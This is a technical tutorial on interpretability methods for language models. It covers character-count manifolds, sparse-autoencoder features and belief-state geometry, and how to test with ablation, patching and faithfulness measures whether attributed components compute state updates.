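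Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace, in three early layers at the last two tokens, was enough to change the line-break prediction. A similar swap in a two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also changed the prediction.

These interventions test the representation but not the heads that write it, though another experiment gives some evidence about the heads. In code diffs, some of the counting heads attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous newline. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew those heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the newline prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect and left a newline as the top prediction. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols, many of which also drew attention away from the previous newline. Code symbols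 could affect the prediction in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than patching the heads directly would give.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in publicly available models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best R² for the count | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
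| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 (GPT-2) | 6 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410m did far better than the larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters, including how much of it has fixed-width lines. The count was always most readable after the first two layers, whereas in Anthropic's study it was already clear within them. In the models that predicted newlines well, three dimensions captured at least 93.9% of the variance in the average activations.

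Public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B also had hill-shaped count features. One Llama feature peaked at about 62 characters, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered nearly the whole line. The selected features spanned a subspace containing most of the curve. Automatically generated labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. When Gurnee and colleagues read examples by hand, they also saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the differences became clear only when they plotted the activations against known counts.

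T-Tech's study gives stronger evidence for how the count is represented than for the mechanism behind it, because it didn't trace the count to attention heads or test what happens when the count is changed. It also used only one line width, so a feature for 62 characters since the last newline would look much the same as one for 88 characters remaining. Testing several widths would distinguish them.

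Other countable quantities may not form such neat curves. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. It found one-dimensional curves covered by overlapping features only when the current token was enough to determine the value. When the model had to combine information across positions, the representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent. Character counting is an exception, since it produces a curve even though the model has to add lengths across many tokens. One possible reason is that fixed-width text is common in training data.

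### How dictionaries divide a curve

A larger dictionary could keep dividing a curve into smaller pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle. Adding features kept lowering the loss slightly, because each feature could cover a shorter arc, and the improvement levelled off only after dozens of features. A large SAE might therefore use many features on common curves and miss rare features, which could include those for a particular state update. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features learned only about 3 million distinct ones.

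It is unclear whether endless subdivision happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped subdividing early. Gurnee and colleagues found that count features covered similar ranges across three dictionary sizes, which is evidence against endless subdivision for character counts.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a curve. A few features can be active together everywhere on the curve and span its subspace, or many features can each cover a different region. SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B fell between the two. For quantities such as dates and temperatures, adding features kept improving reconstruction well after their number exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied. On the curve for years, some features responded to the decade, while others responded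 to the last digit and so fired on every tenth year.

This makes the features for one curve hard to group. Those that cover distant regions can point in different directions and never fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted a model of which features are on (s = 1) or off (s = −1):

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here h accounts for how often a feature fires, and J measures the direct link between two features. A strongly negative J can indicate that two features fire at different points along the same curve. J and a simpler measure of co-activation separated colour, day and temperature features better than decoder similarity did. The comparison used only three features from each group, and Bhalla and colleagues warn that features with mixed roles make the grouping unreliable.

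### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A continuous state can also arise from uncertainty. Othello moves determine the board exactly, but the tokens from a hidden Markov process may be compatible with several hidden states. The list of probabilities that the best predictor keeps for those states is called a belief state, and Bayes' rule updates it after each token x:

new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / (sum of its entries)

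T(x) is a matrix of the probabilities of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has these beliefs about what comes next:

| Tokens seen | A fixed 0 | A fixed 1 | The random bit | Probability that the next token is 1 |
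|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs later.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process whose possible beliefs form a fractal pattern in this triangle. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the three probabilities reproduced the pattern. The map worked on held-out data even when they fitted it to only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre. The detailed pattern emerged gradually during training, so random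 weights alone don't explain it.

Another process had 36 distinct beliefs, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). But the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, so an SAE trained on a single layer could miss part of such a state. Shai and colleagues showed that the models represent beliefs linearly but didn't test how the models update them.

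### How attention builds a belief

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated the update in one-layer transformers trained on the same family of three-state processes. Bayes' rule works step by step, but the attention layer processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. It approximates the belief by adding a separate correction for each token:

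approximate belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

The OV path writes a vector for each kind of token, and each vector points towards a different corner of the triangle. The attention weights shrink with distance at the same rate as the process's dependence on its past. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the influence of a token n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ.

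The sum leaves out how tokens combine as evidence. The table compares the two calculations of the probability of state A after a run of As. Here x is 0.15, and each state produces its own letter 60% of the time and each of the other two letters 20%.

| Tokens seen | Sum of separate corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A, A, A | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 0.90 | 0.81 |

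Piotrowski and colleagues found that activations after attention matched the approximate beliefs and activations after the MLP matched the exact ones, so the MLP makes the nonlinear correction. Attention contributes most of the movement through the triangle, but no component multiplies a stored belief by the latest evidence.

The theory also predicted when the model would need a second head. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, and models with one head performed worse on these processes. With two heads, the model used opposite OV vectors and alternated between them. Attributing the belief to either head alone would miss this arrangement.

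It is less clear whether large language models represent beliefs in this way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Features can form such a shape without representing a belief, so the study tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted more than any single feature did. Three groups clearly passed this test for points near the corners, and four did for points in the interior. The paper describes these results as preliminary evidence.

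The post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) on a language model's estimates of the mean and variance of a list of integers. Within a limited range, moving activations along the curve for the mean changed the model's estimate of the mean without changing its estimate of the variance.

### When to attribute a family or a subspace

A researcher can first plot each feature's average activation against the true quantity, while varying related quantities independently. Overlapping peaks that together cover the quantity's range suggest a family of features. The researcher can then average the model's activations at each value of the quantity and find the subspace that contains most of the variation among these averages. If the family reconstructs the averages well, either the family or the subspace can serve as the target.

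To choose between that target and a single feature, one can compare their attributions at several points along the range. For a move from value a to value b, a component's share is:

share = (w_b − w_a) · (μ_b − μ_a) / ‖μ_b − μ_a‖²

Here w is the component's average write at each value and μ is the average residual stream, both projected onto the subspace. The shares of all the components and the embedding add up to 1. In the circle example, a component responsible for every move has a share of 1 each time, but its effect on feature B is +0.37, then +0.13, then −0.13. When the shares are steady but the single-feature attributions change size or sign, the subspace is the better target. If both point to the same components throughout, a single feature is good enough and easier to interpret.

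Some features in a family may still need separate attribution. One of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for counts of about 20–45 fires mainly when the line is nearly full, so it also contains information about the line's width. The subspace may also contain unrelated information. Gurnee and colleagues considered this less likely for the character count because its subspace is active at most tokens, but assuming there is no unrelated information would be riskier for a state that the model rarely uses.

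## Testing whether the attributed components do the update

Attribution gives each head, MLP layer or neuron a score. A high-scoring component may only have copied the new state, and a low-scoring one may matter through its effect on other components. Researchers can tell these cases apart by intervening on the components if they measure how the state changes as well as what the model predicts.

### Four tests, in order

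In the earlier example of direct attribution, the layer 1 MLP contributed 2.0 to a feature for "D4 is theirs" when a move flipped D4, and −0.6 when another move left D4 unchanged. This made the MLP the leading candidate for the component that updates the state of D4.

The simplest test is to ablate the MLP's write after both moves and see whether the feature still distinguishes the moves. To ablate a write, researchers usually replace it with zeros or with its average over many inputs.

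| Layer 1 MLP | Value if D4 flips | Value if D4 doesn't flip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| Contribution set to zero | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Contribution set to its average, 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Either way, the difference shrinks from 3.4 to 0.8. With the average in place, the feature is still on after the flip, so a researcher who tested only that move might conclude that the update survived. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the two kinds of ablation on five language models. The drops in accuracy from the two kinds correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP layers, but only at 0.80–0.86 for neurons.

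Ablating this MLP only repeats the attribution. The SAE takes the residual stream immediately after the MLP as input, so removing the MLP's output subtracts exactly what attribution assigned to it. Ablation is more informative for earlier components and for features in later layers. Layer 1's attention directly supplied only 0.7 of the difference, but its output also feeds into the MLP. If the MLP's share fell from 2.6 to 1.0 without that input, ablating the attention would remove 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3 of the total difference of 3.4.

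In the next test, the researcher reruns the game with the flip but patches in the component's write from a run with another move. If the component flips the disc, features in later layers should show D4 unflipped, and moves that are legal only because of the flip should become less likely. Continuing the game for several moves is useful because a change to the stored board should affect later predictions too, while a component that only reads the board may affect just the next one.

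A component that only detects the move could pass this test, so the researcher also needs to keep the move fixed and change the old board. A head that copies the finished result would pass both tests, so the researcher then needs to check whether a probe can already decode the flip from the component's input. If it can, the update happened earlier.

The third test is whether unrelated parts of the state stay the same. A write from another move also carries everything else that move changed, so some other squares should change. A game engine can list the squares on which the two boards differ, and a probe can show which squares changed in the model. Changes to squares not on that list are side effects, and replacing only the part of the write that lies along D4's directions should reduce them.

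Finally, the researcher compares the components with random sets of the same size, because removing almost anything from a model does some harm. Li and Subramani define necessity as:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 90%, and falls to 30% without the circuit and 75% without the random set, necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. Their random sets contain the same numbers of heads and MLP layers as the circuit, since a whole MLP layer usually does more than a single head does. For SAE features, they draw the random set from features that attribution scored on the task. Otherwise, many of the random features would be inactive, and removing them would do nothing.

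### Faithfulness and completeness

These tests can also apply to a whole circuit. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of a move that is legal only if D4 flipped minus the logit of one that is legal only if it didn't. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally. Completeness measures how much remains when everything except the circuit works normally:

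faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What works normally | Average m |
|---|---|
| Everything | 5 |
| Only the circuit | 4 |
| Everything except the circuit | 2 |
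| Nothing | 1 |

Faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, and completeness is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. Faithfulness is best at 1, but it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Despite its name, completeness is best at 0, when none of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

*Sparse Transformer* gives a small real example, using simpler versions of the scores that don't subtract a baseline. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a five-layer model assigned "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 MLP neurons active, the probability was still about 94%. Removing those 11 lowered it to about 19%, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

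A circuit that only copies the old state could also score well, so the tests should again use cases where the old and new states lead to different predictions.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits directly from SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as an exact sum:

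x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

Here ε is the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Including it leaves the model's output unchanged, while the features become separate quantities that the researchers can change. The effect of a feature with activation a is:

effect = m(clean run with a set to its value in the other run) − m(clean run)

Measuring this exactly requires a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching estimates it for all the features at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass:

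estimated effect = (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a in the other run − a in the clean run)

The gradient shows how m responds to a tiny change, so the estimate can miss a threshold. Suppose a is 0 in the clean run and 3 in the other, and m = ReLU(a − 1). The true effect is 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at several points between the two values. With ten points, from 0.3 to 3 in steps of 0.3, the gradient is 1 at seven points and 0 at three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

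State updates probably involve such thresholds. Marks and colleagues found that the simple gradient was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there.

On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues later closed most of this gap.

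A circuit small enough for a person to read may explain much less of the model's behavior. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a feature until only 86 nodes remained. The resulting circuit was easy to interpret, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs, while others detected the end of the relative clause, where attention brought in the subject's number.

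Marks and colleagues also left the first two layers out of their faithfulness scores, because components there often respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. Leaving out these layers would be a poor choice for a model like the one He and colleagues studied, which computed the flip of a disc within them.

A separate experiment showed that changes to features can be selective. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then removed the 55 of its circuit's 67 features that they judged irrelevant to profession. On biographies balanced by gender, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing 55 neurons was less selective, even though the researchers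 chose them using the balanced data. The equivalent result for a board would be changing D4 without changing the neighbouring squares.

### What the error term can hide

In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Even a small share of the variance can account for much of a particular behaviour. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

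This matters because a circuit can include error terms. Arora and colleagues also allowed them in the SAE circuits in their comparison. Each error term counts as one node, like a single feature, although it is a vector that may contain many undiscovered features. Suppose the baseline is zero and the total signal for "D4 is theirs" is 5, of which the error supplies 2 and the one feature in the circuit supplies 1.

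| What stays intact | Signal | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 | 1.0 |
| The feature and the error | 3 | 0.6 |
| The error alone | 2 | 0.4 |
| The feature alone | 1 | 0.2 |

Two-thirds of the circuit's faithfulness of 0.6 comes from a part of the activation that nobody has interpreted. Reporting all four rows would make this clear, whereas the 0.6 alone makes the circuit look fairly good.

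The error can also make an important feature look unnecessary. In experiments on SAE features, Li and Subramani fixed each layer's error at its value from the original run. On their tasks, the error contained 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. If an ablation in an early layer stops D4 from flipping, errors from the original run may restore part of the flip in later layers. These errors may also preserve the original event in a patching test. Rerunning the test with errors from the other run would show how much they matter.

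The evidence from Marks and colleagues favours features more in one respect. Removing a few features eliminated the model's performance on subject-verb agreement even when all the errors stayed in place. The errors therefore weren't enough to sustain the behaviour alone, although the features may not have been enough without them either.

A larger SAE may not solve the problem. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from the finding that reconstruction error seems to approach a constant above zero as SAEs grow. It separates the linearly predictable part of the error from the nonlinear part, and reduces the nonlinear part using SAEs trained on earlier components. If an update appears mainly in the error, tracing neurons or the whole layer may be a better next step than training a larger SAE.

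### Backup components and redundant features

An ablation can also fail because another component does the same job. Redundant components both contribute during an ordinary run, while a backup component contributes more only after another has failed. Suppose heads A and B can each write a signal of 4, and the model predicts the right move whenever the total is at least 3.

| Arrangement | Normal total | Without A | Without A, with B's write fixed | Without either |
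|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is redundant | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B is a backup | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If B is redundant with A or acts as its backup, removing A doesn't change the prediction. In the redundant case, removing A still halves the state signal, so the effect can be detected by measuring the feature. In the backup case, the feature's final value doesn't change either. Holding B's write at its original value while removing A then shows what A normally contributes. If B is in a later layer, you can instead measure the feature before B acts.

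*Sparse Transformer* studied a model that completed "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror". Three neurons alone reproduced 96% of the word's original probability, but removing them still left 91% of it. The neurons were therefore nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, and the paper attributes such cases to redundant pathways.

Features can also be redundant because of splitting or absorption, or because several tokens carry the same signal, as they may in the maze models. Ablating features in groups helps, but larger groups do more general damage, so each group needs its own random control.

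### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass the necessity test without describing the task well. It may combine different mechanisms from different examples, or contain components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested for both problems on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in models with up to four billion parameters.

They first found a circuit for each example by taking the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that was also in the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

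For the typical model and task, 89% of an example's heads and MLP layers were also in the task's circuit, compared with only 4% of its neurons. But ablating a task's own heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

They repeated the analysis with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B:

| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit, as a share of normal accuracy |
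|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, and most of the improvement in consistency came from addition. The feature circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons, so they may be easier to inspect. But this experiment gives little reason to expect them to describe a task more reliably than neuron circuits do.

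A circuit can also appear to have no effect because the ablation misses the features that matter. In one of the tasks, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name more than 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Averaging across examples had discarded the features that select the name, so backup components aren't needed to explain the unchanged accuracy.

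The same pattern could occur in Othello, because different lines of discs can flip the same square and the model may use different neurons for different lines. Grouping examples by the direction and length of the line before averaging might reveal circuits that a single average would miss.

In Li and Subramani's work, the choice of attribution method had a surprisingly large effect on the circuits found. For heads and MLP layers, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of those methods, integrated gradients, found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher should therefore check that both methods identify a component before naming it as the source of an update. None of the six tasks required the model to follow a chain of state changes, so how these two overlaps compare could differ on tasks that do.

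### Checking the methods against known answers

Nobody knows the true circuit in most models, so one early approach was to test methods on circuits that other researchers had already mapped by hand. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) tried to recover three such circuits: the ones for naming a recipient, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation.

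Researchers trained a small SAE on the outputs of attention heads for only ten examples. Five had a correct answer, and the other five were similar but had none. For each head, they recorded the most active feature on each example and counted how many of these features appeared only when there was a correct answer. The heads with the most such features went into the circuit. This method took seconds and matched or outperformed three existing methods in all but one comparison.

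On the recipient task in GPT-2 Small, the circuit found with sparse autoencoders had 40 heads, compared with 26 in the hand-mapped one. With only those 40 heads working normally, the correct name's logit was 3.62 higher than the wrong name's, slightly more than the full model's difference of 3.55. With only 40 random heads from outside the circuit working normally, the wrong name's logit was 2.23 higher.

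The method finds heads whose output differs when the task has an answer, which would include heads that only copy a state. It averages each head's output over the whole text, so it can't show where in the text an update happens. The hand-mapped circuits may also be incomplete, as O'Neill and Bui acknowledge.

*Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, provides a better reference by training a model whose units are known in advance. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at each token, so the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. Most of the neurons also have clear meanings. Given descriptions of them, a language model could predict when they were active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

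The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these layers, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. For each true output vector, they then found the closest feature in each model. The transcoder recovered the vectors better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.465 for the SAE. Its reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

This happened even though the layer's output fits the SAE's assumptions perfectly. This is probably because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same outputs, while a transcoder also has to predict which features each input activates. The transcoder had the same structure as the layer it was imitating, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but transcoders also did better with four or 16 active features, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training.

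A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so the transcoder was far from recovering the true units exactly. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in the model's 256-dimensional stream would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24. The result supports using transcoders to study how an MLP computes an update, but a transcoder may still compute the update differently from the MLP.

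The testbed also shows why ablating one neuron in an ordinary model can have side effects. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each sparse neuron's role was mostly spread over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. Removing one dense neuron would therefore remove only part of the intended function and damage many others.

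The model learned from simple children's stories, and the study didn't test state updates. Training a similar sparse model on Othello would give researchers both known neurons and a known board, so they could check directly whether a dictionary finds the neurons that flip a disc.

### What to check when a test fails

| Observed failure | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component doesn't change the prediction | A redundant or backup component | Measure the state feature, fix the other components' writes, then ablate them in groups |
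| The gradient estimate is near zero, but ablation has a large effect | A threshold between the two inputs | Use integrated gradients or patch the component directly |
| A patch changes the state feature but not later predictions | The model uses another copy of the state, or doesn't use this feature | Patch every position and layer where a probe can read the state |
| A patch changes the next prediction but none after it | The component reads the state instead of changing it | Trace the state feature further back |
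| The component writes the same thing whatever the old state was | It detects the event | Look for later components that combine the event with the old state |
| Unrelated parts of the state change | The other event changed them too, or the component has several roles | Compare the changes with the rules, then patch only the relevant directions |
| A random set does as much harm | The model needs the components for many tasks | Ablate them on other tasks, then test neurons or features |
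| Faithfulness collapses without the error term | The dictionary missed part of the mechanism | Test the error alone, then trace the original neurons or the whole layer |
| The average circuit fails on individual examples | Several mechanisms became mixed together | Group examples by type of update and sequence length |
| An intervention works in a transcoder but not in the original model | The transcoder computes the update differently | Trace the feature to neurons and repeat the test on them |
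| Another random seed leads to different components | The attribution depends on the dictionary | Attribute groups of features or a subspace, then patch the components both runs found |
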